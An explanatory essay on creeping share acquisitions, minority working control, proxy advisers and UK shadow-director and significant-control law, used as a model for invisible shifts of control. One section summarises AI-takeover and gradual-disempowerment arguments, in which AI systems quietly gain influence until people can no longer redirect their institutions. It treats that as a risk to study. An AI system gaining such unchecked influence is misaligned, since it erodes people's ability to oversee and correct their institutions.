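# Creeping corporate takeovers and ownership-disclosure rules as a model of invisible control shifts

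## How a company can change hands before anything visible changes

In a creeping acquisition, a buyer gains control of a company through a series of share purchases, without making an open offer to all shareholders. Control means the power to direct what an organisation does, whether or not anyone is using that power. Because a buyer can collect shares quietly on a stock exchange, control may move to a new holder months before customers, employees or even the company's own directors notice. In response, many countries have adopted ownership-disclosure rules, which require investors to identify themselves once their holdings reach a set size. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a comparable risk in institutions that hand decisions to AI systems. The two literatures developed separately, so any comparison between them is an inference from both.

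### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of whatever the company pays out and, usually, one vote, but no right to run the business. In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are registered, § 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, places the business under the direction of a board. Directors must be human beings but need not own shares. Shareholders elect the board, normally once a year, and the board appoints the chief executive and the other senior officers.

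A hypothetical company that makes water pumps has 100 million shares, each carrying one vote and trading at 10, so it is worth 1 billion in total. (The amounts have no currency because the example applies both British and American rules to the same company.) All nine directors stand for election every year, and at first no shareholder owns more than 1 percent.

When ownership is this scattered, shareholders have little reason to pay attention. Someone with 1,000 shares has one vote in every 100,000. If better directors would raise the company's value by a tenth, that person would gain 1,000, but would gain just as much by ignoring the election, because one small holding almost never decides the result. Lawyers call this rational apathy. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting*, part of a free law textbook, extends the point to professional investors: an index fund holds much the same shares as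 its rivals and competes with them on cost, so money it spends studying votes helps them as much as itself.

Few shareholders attend the annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to vote their shares. The board sends out the proxy forms at the company's expense, while a challenger must pay for a rival campaign alone. Suppose a holder of 1 percent of the pump company spends 2 million on a campaign that adds 100 million to its value. The holder's share of the gain is 1 million, for a net loss of 1 million.

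### Owning, voting, directing and managing

The owner of a one-person business also makes its large decisions and does its daily work. A listed company splits these roles, which affects what an outsider can see.

The person who votes a share may not be its owner. A proxy openly separates voting from ownership, while timing can do so less openly. Under § 211 of the Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*, and the sections that follow it, the board may fix a "record date" between 10 and 60 days before a meeting, and whoever holds the shares on that date may vote them. Someone who sells the next morning generally keeps the vote but has no money left at stake.

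The board directs the company, and the officers and their staff manage it from day to day. Even a majority shareholder cannot bypass the board. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) summarises a 2015 Delaware case in which a majority shareholder tried to choose a company's officers directly. The shareholder relied on a bylaw, one of the company's internal rules, that let shareholders remove officers. The court struck the bylaw down because, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone*, it would have kept the directors from doing one of their most important jobs.

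Whoever can choose the directors can therefore change the managers and the strategy through them. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove the entire board at any time without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, on which only some of the seats, often a third, come up for election each year. Shareholders can remove its members only for cause, so a new majority holder may have to wait through two annual meetings to replace most of the directors.

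### Four routes to control

In a merger, the boards of two companies agree on terms and put them to a shareholder vote. In a tender offer, the bidder can go directly to the shareholders without needing the board's agreement. The bidder publicly offers all of them a fixed price, usually above the market price, for a limited time, and each decides alone whether to sell. The US securities regulator notes in *Tender offer* that a bidder may set a minimum number of shares to be tendered. Someone who wants 51 million shares of the pump company at 13 each would have to pay 663 million, but with a minimum of 51 million, the bidder could walk away without buying any if shareholders tendered only 40 million. A proxy contest requires no large purchase, because the challenger nominates rival directors and asks the other shareholders to vote for them.

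One recent fight used all three of these routes. In December 2025 the board of Warner Bros. Discovery, the American film and television group, agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix for $27.75 a share. Paramount, a rival studio, made a tender offer directly to Warner's shareholders of $30 a share for the whole company. *Paramount fires back at Warner Bros. bid, launching proxy fight* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in January Paramount said it would also nominate its own candidates for Warner's board and sue for more information about the Netflix deal. The annual meeting did not have to settle the contest, because Paramount raised its price to $31, Netflix withdrew, and in late February Warner's board signed a merger agreement with Paramount, which it had repeatedly turned away. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips,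 2026) gives 6 October 2026 as the closing date. All of this was visible to anyone who followed the business news. By the end of February Warner's shares had gained 130 percent since Paramount's interest became public, according to Bloomberg's *Paramount Beats Netflix in Months-Long Fight for Warner Bros* (2026).

A creeping acquisition happens without the publicity of a formal tender offer. Enriques and Gatti (2014) define it as taking *de facto* control of a company without launching one. In his 1977 article *Open Market Purchases*, Martin Lipton recalled that gradual buying on the exchange had been the usual way to take over an American company until Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968, which introduced federal rules on disclosure and tender offers. The tender offer rules protect shareholders who receive an offer, and courts mostly declined to extend them to ordinary market purchases.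 Lipton observed that in such purchases shareholders decide to sell on their own, without influence from the anonymous buyer.

### From nothing to 51 percent

Suppose that about 400,000 of the pump company's shares trade on a normal day, and that one buyer takes 100,000 of them. Suppose too that the price stays at 10, an assumption that favors the buyer, since steady demand would tend to push the price up. No rule requires anyone to disclose anything.

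After 49 trading days the buyer has spent 49 million and owns 4.9 percent of the company. Outsiders can see the price and the number of shares traded, but not who is trading. The company's shareholder register may not identify the buyer either, because shares are often registered in the name of a bank or broker. Edward Weinfeld, a federal judge quoted by Lipton, thought that at this stage the target was unlikely to know an offer was possible, and that the block was too small to worry other shareholders. Lipton gives several reasons for stopping at 4.9 percent. The buyer has some standing with management if it wants to propose a friendly deal, learns the price at which large amounts of stock are available, and makes a profit if someone else later bids more.

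The buyer passes 5 percent a day or so later, after spending another million. Nothing inside the company signals this. American law requires anyone who holds more than 5 percent to report it. According to the treatise *Federal And State Takeover Laws*, the rule exists to prevent secret acquisitions that the target discovers too late to act on.

At 15 percent, roughly seven months in, the buyer has spent 150 million and has at least fifteen times as many votes as any other shareholder. The price may have drifted up, managers may suspect that somebody is accumulating shares, and brokers may gossip, but nobody can tell from the trading record alone whether the shares are going to one patient buyer or thirty unconnected ones. If the buyer votes its 15 million shares at the annual meeting, the count may show an unusual block, but a buyer who wants to stay hidden can abstain.

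Reaching thirty percent takes the buyer about fourteen months and 300 million. By then the buyer may well have working control, which means control with less than half of the votes because the other shareholders are scattered or do not vote. The fewer of them vote, the more likely this is. The power to replace the directors may already have passed to someone they have never heard of, while they go on running the company exactly as before. Once the buyer telephones the chair, the directors know who their seats depend on and may begin to weigh that person's wishes, but the public still sees the same nine names on the annual report. The first outward sign might be a decision that makes little sense on its own, such as selling a factory cheaply to another of the buyer's firms.

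Two years after the first purchase, the buyer holds 51 percent of the shares and no longer depends on how many other shareholders vote. A majority of the shares is enough for a quorum under Delaware's default rule, so the buyer could hold a valid meeting with no other shareholder present and vote out the entire board. Trading has probably thinned because fewer than half of the shares are still in other hands, but this gives outsiders only weak evidence of a change in control, since trading thins for many reasons.

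The sellers have unknowingly given up 153 million, because the buyer paid 510 million at the market price for shares that would have cost 663 million in the tender offer at 13. Those who keep their shares may do worse. Enriques and Gatti warn that once the buyer has enough shares and stops buying, the price is likely to fall below its level before the purchases began, leaving the remaining shareholders with minority stakes in a company that somebody else controls.

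When a buyer builds a controlling stake by acquiring shares from other shareholders, no money enters or leaves the company, and the company is not a party to the trades. It remains the same legal person, with the same patents, leases and employment contracts. The chief executive stays until the board decides otherwise, and the board stays until shareholders vote. A buyer who has paid for a working business also has good reason not to disturb it at once. Sales, headcount and product quality reflect how the company is currently run, so they don't reveal the buyer's power to change it until the buyer uses that power, which may not happen for years.

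### The question about AI

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters were watching for the wrong event, and that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people can no longer do much to change the direction of events. That point may come years before AI visibly transforms the economy. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo granted that the arguments were inconclusive and that the economic change might come first. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any seizure of power. Firms and governments adopt AI systems that do the work better or more cheaply. The economy grows and elections go on. Politicians still pass the laws, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing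 law is. People might then lose the ability to redirect their institutions well before output falls or anyone comes to harm.

Delegating a decision is not in itself a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that what counts is whether people keep practical ways to change objectives, rules and authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the concern that in armed forces, small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until the authority has gone. Others doubt this gradual story, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. The dispute is about AI influence, the degree to which an institution's decisions would differ if its AI systems had advised or acted differently. Imagine a bank that consults an AI system on every loan. AI influence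 over its lending is substantial if a system with different advice would have changed 300 of its last 1,000 decisions, and zero if the loan officers would have made the same decisions whatever the system advised. This definition does not depend on whether the loans turn out well, though it leaves open how to measure AI influence in a real institution.

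## Working control with a minority of the votes

With 30 percent of the pump company, the buyer may already be able to choose its directors. How small a stake is enough for this became a practical question in the 1920s, as the shares of the largest American companies spread among hundreds of thousands of people. Later writers start from the answer that the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means gave in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932).

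### Five classes of control

A year before the book, Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished between having an interest in a business and having power over it, which people usually lump together as ownership. When a child inherits a firm, the child has the interest but a guardian has the power. Means argued that control of a company with a board normally belongs to whoever has the actual power to choose a majority of the directors. One exception was a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt. Means then sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929 into five classes, leaving out the roughly 1 percent that were in receivership.

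| Class of control | What it rests on | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | One person or small group owns nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Majority control | More than half of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Control through a legal device | A structure that yields most of the votes for a small investment | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A large stake among scattered holders | 23% | 14% |
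| Management control | No large holder, so the managers decide who collects the proxies | 44% | 58% |

The most common legal device was the pyramid. If someone owns just over half of one company, and that company owns just over half of another, they control both with little more than a quarter of the capital in the second. The Van Sweringen brothers used a chain of such companies to control eight large railroads, with assets of more than $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million.

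Financiers called minority control "working control." In the largest class of companies, those under management control, nobody owns enough stock to dominate. The biggest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 percent of its stock, and the top twenty together held 2.7 percent. An ordinary shareholder could ignore the election or sign a proxy in favor of a committee that the managers had picked. Since that committee's votes elected the board, the managers in effect chose their own successors. The nearest parallel Means found was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals who select the next Pope.

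Many of these entries were, by Means's account, careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two thirds of the companies, and for some of the others he relied on what Wall Street generally believed. Historians have since disputed how typical such scattered ownership was. Cheffins and Bank (2009) surveyed that work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and still thought the separation of ownership and control was a fair starting point for large American companies.

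### Where the 15 percent figure comes from

Berle and Means estimated that about 15 percent was the smallest stake that could control a company without management's help, according to *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026), a study by a judge on Delaware's business court. The estimate seems to be based heavily on one fight for control, which Means described at length.

John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had dominated it for years. He fell out with its chairman, Colonel Stewart, and asked him to resign. Stewart refused and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery at the next election of directors, in early 1929. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense and hired eminent lawyers. Stewart had the whole board behind him and courted the 16,000 employees who owned shares. Four days before the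 election, both sides reportedly claimed they had won. Rockefeller's candidates won with 65 percent of the votes cast.

The vote totals make the case look like a weaker test of what a 15 percent stake can do, because Rockefeller would have won without his own shares. Of the 9.28 million shares in existence, about 5.52 million went to his side and 2.95 million to Stewart's. Without Rockefeller's own holding of roughly 1.35 million, he would still have won by 4.17 million to 2.95 million. The stake did give him standing and a reason to fight. Means wondered whether someone with less prestige could have kept control with 15 percent, and the totals suggest that he was right to doubt it.

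Other writers have set different thresholds. In 1927 the economist William Ripley judged that a block of 15 or 20 percent of the votes could never lose among 300,000 scattered holdings. Means used 20 percent as a rough border between minority and management control, and no known holder owned more than 5 percent of any company he classed as management-controlled. *"Acquisitions" and "Groups" Under Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act* (Powell, 1971) quotes the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, who in 1969 called 10 percent the figure in common use for public companies but suspected that it was too low. Several American statutes presume control at 20 or 25 percent. No single figure can be right for every company, because the same stake gives more control where fewer of the other holders vote.

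### How many other votes a block needs

Suppose a buyer owns 20 million of the pump company's 100 million shares, and the other shareholders vote three quarters of their 80 million shares, or 60 million. With the buyer's shares, that makes 80 million votes, so a majority takes more than 40 million. The buyer therefore needs just over 20 million of the other shareholders' votes, or just over a third of them.

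The general rule follows the same steps. Let *b* be the block's share of all the votes, *t* the turnout among the other shares, and *p* the fraction of those other votes that go the block's way. The block's side collects *b* + *pt*(1 − *b*), and its opponents collect (1 − *p*)*t*(1 − *b*). Setting the first above the second and solving for *p* gives the condition for winning:

*p* > 1/2 − *b* / (2*t*(1 − *b*))

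The table gives the support that a block needs from the other voters, at three levels of turnout among them.

| Size of block | Turnout 50% | Turnout 75% | Turnout 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| 10% | 38.9% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 15% | 32.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 26.2% |

If half of the other shares vote, a shareholder with just over a third of all shares wins even if every other voter is opposed. If 75 percent of the other shares vote, winning against unanimous opposition takes about 43 percent. These figures assume a choice between two options, one vote per share, and a result that depends only on the votes cast.

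It also leaves *p* open, and much depends on how the other shareholders decide. A small block looks most powerful if they are assumed to vote at random. Suppose 10,000 other holders each cast 0.006 percent of the company's shares, 60 percent in total, and each decides by coin toss. The gap between the two sides then has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 0.6 percent of the shares, which is 0.006 percent times the square root of 10,000. A holder of 1 percent who always votes the same way loses only when the gap runs against it by more than 1 percent, or 1.67 standard deviations, so it wins about 95 percent of the time.

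That result depends on the coins being independent, but shareholders read the same news and often take the same advice. Suppose that in any one election all 10,000 have the same chance of siding with the block, and that this chance varies between elections along a bell curve centered on 50 percent with a standard deviation of five points. The correlation between any two holders' votes is then only 0.01, but the typical gap grows tenfold, to 6 percent of the shares, and the small block wins about 57 percent of the time. If all 10,000 copy one adviser whose choice is a coin toss, the adviser decides every election without owning a share, and the block wins half the time, as often as if it owned nothing.

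### Influence over other people's votes

Berle and Means had left room for this. Control, they wrote, could "conceivably" exist without any ownership interest.

In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, ran four candidates for the board of the oil company Exxon Mobil, arguing that Exxon was preparing badly for the move away from fossil fuels. The firm held about 0.02 percent of the shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). By the formula above, a stake that size lowers the support a challenger needs from 50 percent to 49.99 percent. Small investors, who usually back management, reportedly owned 40 percent of the company. Even so, ExxonMobil (2021) announced that it expected three of Engine No. 1's candidates to join nine of its own on the board.

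The votes came from holders roughly a thousand times larger. BlackRock owned 6.7 percent of Exxon, and Vanguard and State Street owned 13.9 percent between them, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). All three, the biggest managers of index funds, voted for at least two of the challengers, as did several large public pension funds. BlackRock thought that Exxon's plans for the energy transition were inadequate and that its directors had too little industry experience, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021).

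Engine No. 1 won three of twelve board seats, too few to control the company. To win another vote, it would have had to persuade BlackRock and Vanguard again, whereas an owner of 20 percent can cast the same votes the next year.

Index funds, which buy the shares in a market index and hold them for as long as they stay in it, had the lasting voting power in that election. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together are the largest shareholder in 88 percent of S&P 500 companies, according to research cited in *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026). A dozen or so professionals at the three firms decide how to vote those holdings. Index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, according to a summary of the same work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If they all voted together, they would need one third of the other votes to win, the same as the 20 percent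 holder in the pump company. But they often vote differently, as they did at Exxon, where BlackRock backed three challengers and Vanguard backed two.

Because studying every ballot is rarely worth the effort, many investors buy advice on how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate this business. Their effect is hard to measure because an adviser and an investor may independently dislike the same director. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, in *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), controlled for the features of companies that investors care about anyway, and estimated that an ISS recommendation shifted 6 to 10 percent of the votes in uncontested director elections, well below what many people had supposed. Malenko and Shen, in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), used a cleaner comparison. ISS looked more closely at executive pay in companies whose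 returns fell below a cutoff, so companies just under and just over the cutoff were much alike except in how often ISS opposed their executive pay. In 2010 and 2011, a negative recommendation cut support for executive pay by 25 percentage points.

Pay votes do not bind the board, and an investor may defer to an adviser on pay but make its own decision on directors. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and neither shows that an adviser can pick a company's directors. Both estimates are much larger than Engine No. 1's 0.02 percent stake.

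### The fight over who should decide

American regulators now treat this influence as a problem. Brian Daly, who runs the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained in January 2026 that proxy advisers had gained power over companies without buying a share. In *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he attributes this power to default settings. Many fund managers use an adviser's recommendations as their standing instructions, and overriding any of them takes effort. Daly asked whether clients should worry when a manager's record on contested matters nearly matches an adviser's standard policy, and admitted that the SEC's past guidance had encouraged the habit.

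An executive order of December 2025 told the SEC to consider making the advisers register and disclose more about their methods and conflicts. It also raised the question of whether managers who follow the same adviser might legally count as a single group of shareholders. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating both firms for unfair competition, and Florida sued them in November 2025, according to JD Supra's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*. The firms have challenged a Texas disclosure law in court, but they have also changed their product. Glass Lewis is replacing its standard guidelines with policies tailored to each client, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals*. If clients choose different policies, their votes will move together less.

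Some managers are turning to AI instead. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both advisers with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first major asset manager to do so. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system analyzes data on more than 3,000 annual meetings to advise portfolio managers. Daly welcomed such tools, provided that people check the output and can trace how the system reached it, because they could review hundreds of ballots against a client's stated values at almost no cost.

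Daly's point about defaults applies here too. A delegated decision is one that an AI system makes, or that a person approves without forming an independent judgment. Whether JPMorgan's votes are delegated in this sense depends on how often its portfolio managers depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations, and on whether they look into the question before agreeing. Moving the advice in-house ends the influence of ISS and Glass Lewis over those votes, but the portfolio managers may still not be using their own judgment. The votes of different asset managers could become more or less correlated. A dozen asset managers with different systems would vote more independently than a dozen clients of ISS, but if their systems shared one underlying model, they might tend to vote the same way on the same ballots without choosing to.

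The SEC has meanwhile made it easier not to vote. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in early December 2026, confirms that managers of index funds and their clients may agree that the manager will not vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters. It also covers mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors choose. Managers who vote stay responsible for the result even when they use an adviser, as the SEC's chair said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

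Mirror voting by index funds can reduce the number of votes a creeping acquirer needs from other shareholders. Suppose index funds own 25 million of the pump company's shares, the buyer owns 20 million, and three quarters of the other 55 million vote. If the funds vote on their own judgment, the buyer needs about 23.1 million votes from others. If the funds instead vote in proportion to everyone else, the buyer needs only about 10.6 million. Abstention has the same effect where only votes cast count. Either policy helps a buyer whom the funds would have opposed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mirroring the Market* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a fund owns 50 of 100 shares and only one other shareholder votes, so that shareholder's ballot determines how the fund's 50 shares are voted.

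Such cases have been rare. Hu and colleagues recounted about 645,000 ballot items from 2005 to 2025 as if index funds had mirrored the other shareholders' votes. In June 2026 they reported that only 12 results would have changed, none of them in a director election. In a version revised in September, they put the changes at under half a percent, which is fewer than about 3,200 items, and possibly far fewer, depending on how one counts. In both versions, many more results would have changed if the funds had copied the advisers or management. The evidence is less useful for judging creeping takeovers because it comes from past elections, when no buyer was planning around funds that had promised to mirror other votes. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in the June version that behavior might change.

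Pass-through voting may help incumbents more than buyers. By July 2026, 507,000 Vanguard investors with $151.3 billion were choosing a voting policy, up from 82,000 investors with $9 billion a year before. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that 38 percent of the selections, weighted by assets, were for voting with the board and 1 percent were for mirroring other shareholders' votes. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad relied on similar deference from shareholders.

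### Power that nobody has used

A skeptic can object that a block gives its owner nothing until somebody contests an election. Rockefeller supposedly controlled Standard Oil of Indiana for years, but the first time the chairman refused an order from him, he had to fight an expensive campaign whose outcome was in doubt until the last week. On this view, he had been in control only as long as management agreed with him. Means partly conceded the point, saying that minority control can continue quietly while business is good, but that a crisis may show how much the controlling group depends on the managers it appointed. The formula does not resolve this either, since nobody knows *p* before the vote.

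Control is defined as a power, so a shareholder can have it without using it. Deborah DeMott, a legal scholar whom Laster quotes, describes shareholder control as often latent, and directors may give way to it without a contest. Contests also tend to happen when both sides think they might win, so a long period without one is to be expected both when control is very secure and when no one has it. If only contested power counted, the strongest holders would never appear to control anything.

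Years without a contest cannot separate the two cases, so other evidence is needed. Means counted the United States Rubber Company as minority-controlled, for example. The du Pont family reportedly held 14 percent of its votes, and nobody had fought an election over it, but a director of the du Ponts' own company had replaced its president. The appointment suggests that the board was listening to the du Ponts, though the directors may simply have thought their man the best candidate.

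The reply is also much stronger for large stakes than for small ones. If 75 percent of the other shares are voted, a 30 percent holder of the pump company loses only if almost four fifths of those votes are cast against it, and directors can work that out without waiting for an election. A 5 percent holder would need 46.5 percent of the other votes, and a board with a decent record could reasonably expect to win.

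## Control through advice that boards habitually follow

A person with no shares and no seat on the board can still direct a company if its directors keep doing what that person tells them. Berle and Means thought control without ownership was conceivable. British company law recognises one form of it in section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which defines a shadow director as a person on whose "directions or instructions" the directors of a company are "accustomed to act". A shadow director may become liable alongside the actual directors, so courts have had to decide how far a board must follow someone's instructions for the definition to apply.

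### What each part of the definition requires

In *Secretary of State v Deverell* (2001), a case about disqualifying people from running companies, the Court of Appeal read "directions or instructions" widely enough to include advice. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge had looked for a board that did as it was told and used no substantial judgment of its own. Lord Justice Morritt thought this added a condition that Parliament had not written. He reasoned that direction, instruction and advice all involve guidance, as the High Court judge Morgan (2018) set out in *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others*. A court decides whether a communication was a direction, whatever the two sides called it, and proof of the communication and its consequence will usually be enough. The influence may cover only part of the company's business.

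"The directors" means the board collectively. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, a 2004 case, the judge required that all of them, or at least a consistent majority, follow the outsider. On the pump company's nine-member board, an outsider whom the same five directors always obey could qualify, but one who commands only three would not unless others habitually went along.

"Accustomed" implies a habit, which takes time to form. Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors (2005)* summarises a case in which the judge, Kim Lewison, held that a person becomes a shadow director only once the board has grown used to following their instructions. Deals the person made with the company before that point remain valid. No particular instruction marks the change, just as no single purchase gave the pump company's buyer working control.

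The definition has exceptions. Directors may act on advice given "in a professional capacity" without making their lawyer or accountant a shadow director. This exception applies only if the advice is the sole reason for suspicion. An accountant who advises on tax is safe, but one who also chooses which suppliers the company pays may not be. The current text, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, also protects government ministers who offer guidance and people who use powers that legislation gives them. A parent company gets a narrower exemption, under which its subsidiary's habit of obeying it does not by itself bring certain directors' duties into play.

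### People who act as directors without an appointment

A de facto director does a director's job without a valid appointment. In *Re Hydrodam* (1994), quoted in The In-House Lawyer's *De facto directors*, Mr Justice Millett described such a person as one who "claims and purports to be a director". A shadow director typically claims not to be one and leaves the formal decisions to the board. To prove shadow directorship, Millett required a claimant to identify the directors and show that the outsider directed them and that they habitually complied. He also expected the board to have used no discretion of its own, but *Deverell* later relaxed this part of the test.

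A company can sit on another company's board, and a liquidator argued that the people running such a corporate director must automatically be shadow directors. Millett rejected this argument, which would have made the concept much broader. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in 2010, in a case where one man had taken all the relevant decisions for a group of companies through their sole corporate director. By three votes to two, the judges held that he was not a de facto director because he had acted only as a director of the corporate director.

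Whether influence is open or hidden does not reliably distinguish shadow directors from de facto directors. Morritt pointed out that a shadow director need not hide, since a foreign owner may openly send instructions to a local board. In *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker observed that both kinds of director have real influence, which may be concealed, open or a mixture of the two. The same person can be both. Being consulted by the board usually does not make someone a de facto director because, as the Court of Appeal said in a 2014 case, the person consulted is not the one making the decision.

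### Inferring control from compliance

A court has to work out afterwards whether a board habitually followed someone's advice, often from the records of a failed company. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes a recent case in which a company held no board meetings, kept no record of its decisions and had a nominal director who followed orders. Another man decided which creditors to pay, instructed the solicitors, dealt with employment contracts and eventually steered the company into liquidation. The judge found that he was both a shadow and a de facto director. Control of one vital function can be enough for such a finding. In the disqualification case that Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* summarises, two men decided how three companies spent their trading income and which trade creditors they paid.

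Cases are easy when the board was absent, because only the adviser could have made the decisions. When directors have met, read the papers and agreed, their compliance is much weaker evidence, because they may have been persuaded by the advice rather than obeying it. Morritt's approach avoids having to prove what anyone was thinking, but it risks catching an adviser whose recommendations the board would have adopted anyway. For de facto directors, the Supreme Court resolves one such doubt in the defendant's favor. If the acts could equally be those of a shareholder or consultant, the court should assume that they were.

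### Duties and liabilities

Some consequences arise only if the company becomes insolvent. A shadow director may then be disqualified and may have to contribute to the company's debts for wrongful trading, which means carrying on business after insolvency had become unavoidable. The law was less clear on whether a shadow director also owes the company loyalty while it is solvent. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison thought that indirect influence would not usually create fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that directors owe because they manage other people's property.

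Mr Justice Newey took a stricter view in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013). According to Burges Salmon's *Do shadow directors owe duties too*, the claim was that Bloch, an appointed director of Centenary Holdings, and Richards, a consultant to it, had caused the company to make nine payments of more than £10 million in 2004 and 2005. Newey held both men liable. He reasoned that a person who instructs a board can reasonably be expected to do so in the company's interests. The next year, the Court of Appeal suggested that the point was not settled. In 2015 Parliament amended the Act so that directors' general duties apply to shadow directors as far as they are capable of applying.

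The duties extend only as far as the instructions, as Trower (2019) held in *Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor*. An outsider who dictates the pump company's choice of suppliers must be loyal to the company in that choice, but owes it no duty over executive pay if the board sets pay alone.

### The register of people with significant control

Shadow directorship usually comes to light in litigation, after the damage is done. A UK reporting rule covers some of the same influence by requiring most companies to identify their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the public registry. Companies listed on the main London market are exempt. Since 18 November 2025, companies covered by the rule no longer have to keep their own registers of these people, according to Mondaq's *Draft updated statutory guidance on the PSC regime*.

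A person qualifies as a person with significant control by holding more than 25 percent of a company's shares, more than 25 percent of its votes, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board. A fourth condition covers anyone who has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, "significant influence or control", and a fifth applies the same idea to trusts and partnerships. Under the *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), control means being able to direct a company's activities, and significant influence means being able to ensure that the company generally adopts the activities one wants.

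This condition is broader than shadow directorship. It covers unused powers, such as an absolute right to replace the chief executive or to veto the business plan. It covers someone who regularly directs "a significant section of the board", which might be three directors of nine, and someone whom the board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions. It also covers influence over shareholders, though a recommendation on a single vote does not count. The guidance gives the example of a founder who has sold most of their shares but still makes voting recommendations that the holders of a majority of the votes "always or almost always" follow.

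The guidance also lists roles that do not qualify on their own, such as lawyers, management consultants, suppliers, customers, lenders and regulators. This exemption may not apply if the role differs materially from its usual form, or if it is only one of several ways the person can influence the company. The company must investigate this itself, and the guidance sets no percentage for "almost always". Two companies with the same adviser and the same habits could therefore file different answers in good faith.

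### A lender, a consultant and a computer program

Boards often do what their lenders ask. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison accepted that a lender may closely monitor how its money is used and attach conditions to its support, even if the directors feel they have little practical choice. Such strong influence does not make a lender a director, and the same is true of a customer large enough to dictate terms.

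*Standish* shows the limits of the principle. Bowlplex, a British bowling company, broke a promise to the Royal Bank of Scotland to keep its debt low relative to its earnings. Through two restructurings, a subsidiary of the bank acquired 60 percent of the shares. It also placed an observer on the board. Shareholders alleged that the observer made the company choose a consultant from the bank's shortlist, had the consultant installed as chairman and told him to dismiss the managing director. For the purposes of the hearing, the bank accepted that these facts would make its observer a shadow director. The shareholders still lost. They were challenging the second restructuring, and by their own account the company had agreed to it because the bank's commercial pressure left no alternative. Trower held that this contradicted any claim that the board had acted on instructions.

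Without the bank's influence, the company would have behaved very differently in the restructuring. The legal test therefore depends on how influence works as well as how much there is. A lender may threaten to withdraw its own money, but it takes on duties if it habitually tells the board what to do. A practical reason for this distinction is that, as Witney warns, lenders and large shareholders may change their behavior if they fear becoming shadow directors by accident.

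A consultant whose advice the board always follows is harder to classify. Suppose that over three years the pump company's directors accept all 40 of a consultant's recommendations, and that all 40 turn out well. Section 251 has no exemption for outsiders whose advice is good. The title of consultant doesn't settle the matter either, as Richards discovered, although a consultant who gives only professional advice falls within the exception. If the minutes show that the directors ordered second opinions and argued over the figures, the 40 approvals may mean only that a careful board and a good adviser tend to agree. If the directors approved every paper without a question, the approvals look more like habitual obedience. The best test would be how the directors responded to a bad recommendation, but this consultant never made one.

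In one real case, a computer program had the consultant's role. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that it had put an algorithm called Vital on its board. The firm reportedly made no investment without Vital's approval, according to Best Lawyers. A human outsider with a veto over every investment would have a good chance of counting as a shadow director, and an absolute veto would probably satisfy the UK register's fourth condition, but both rules apply only to a person.

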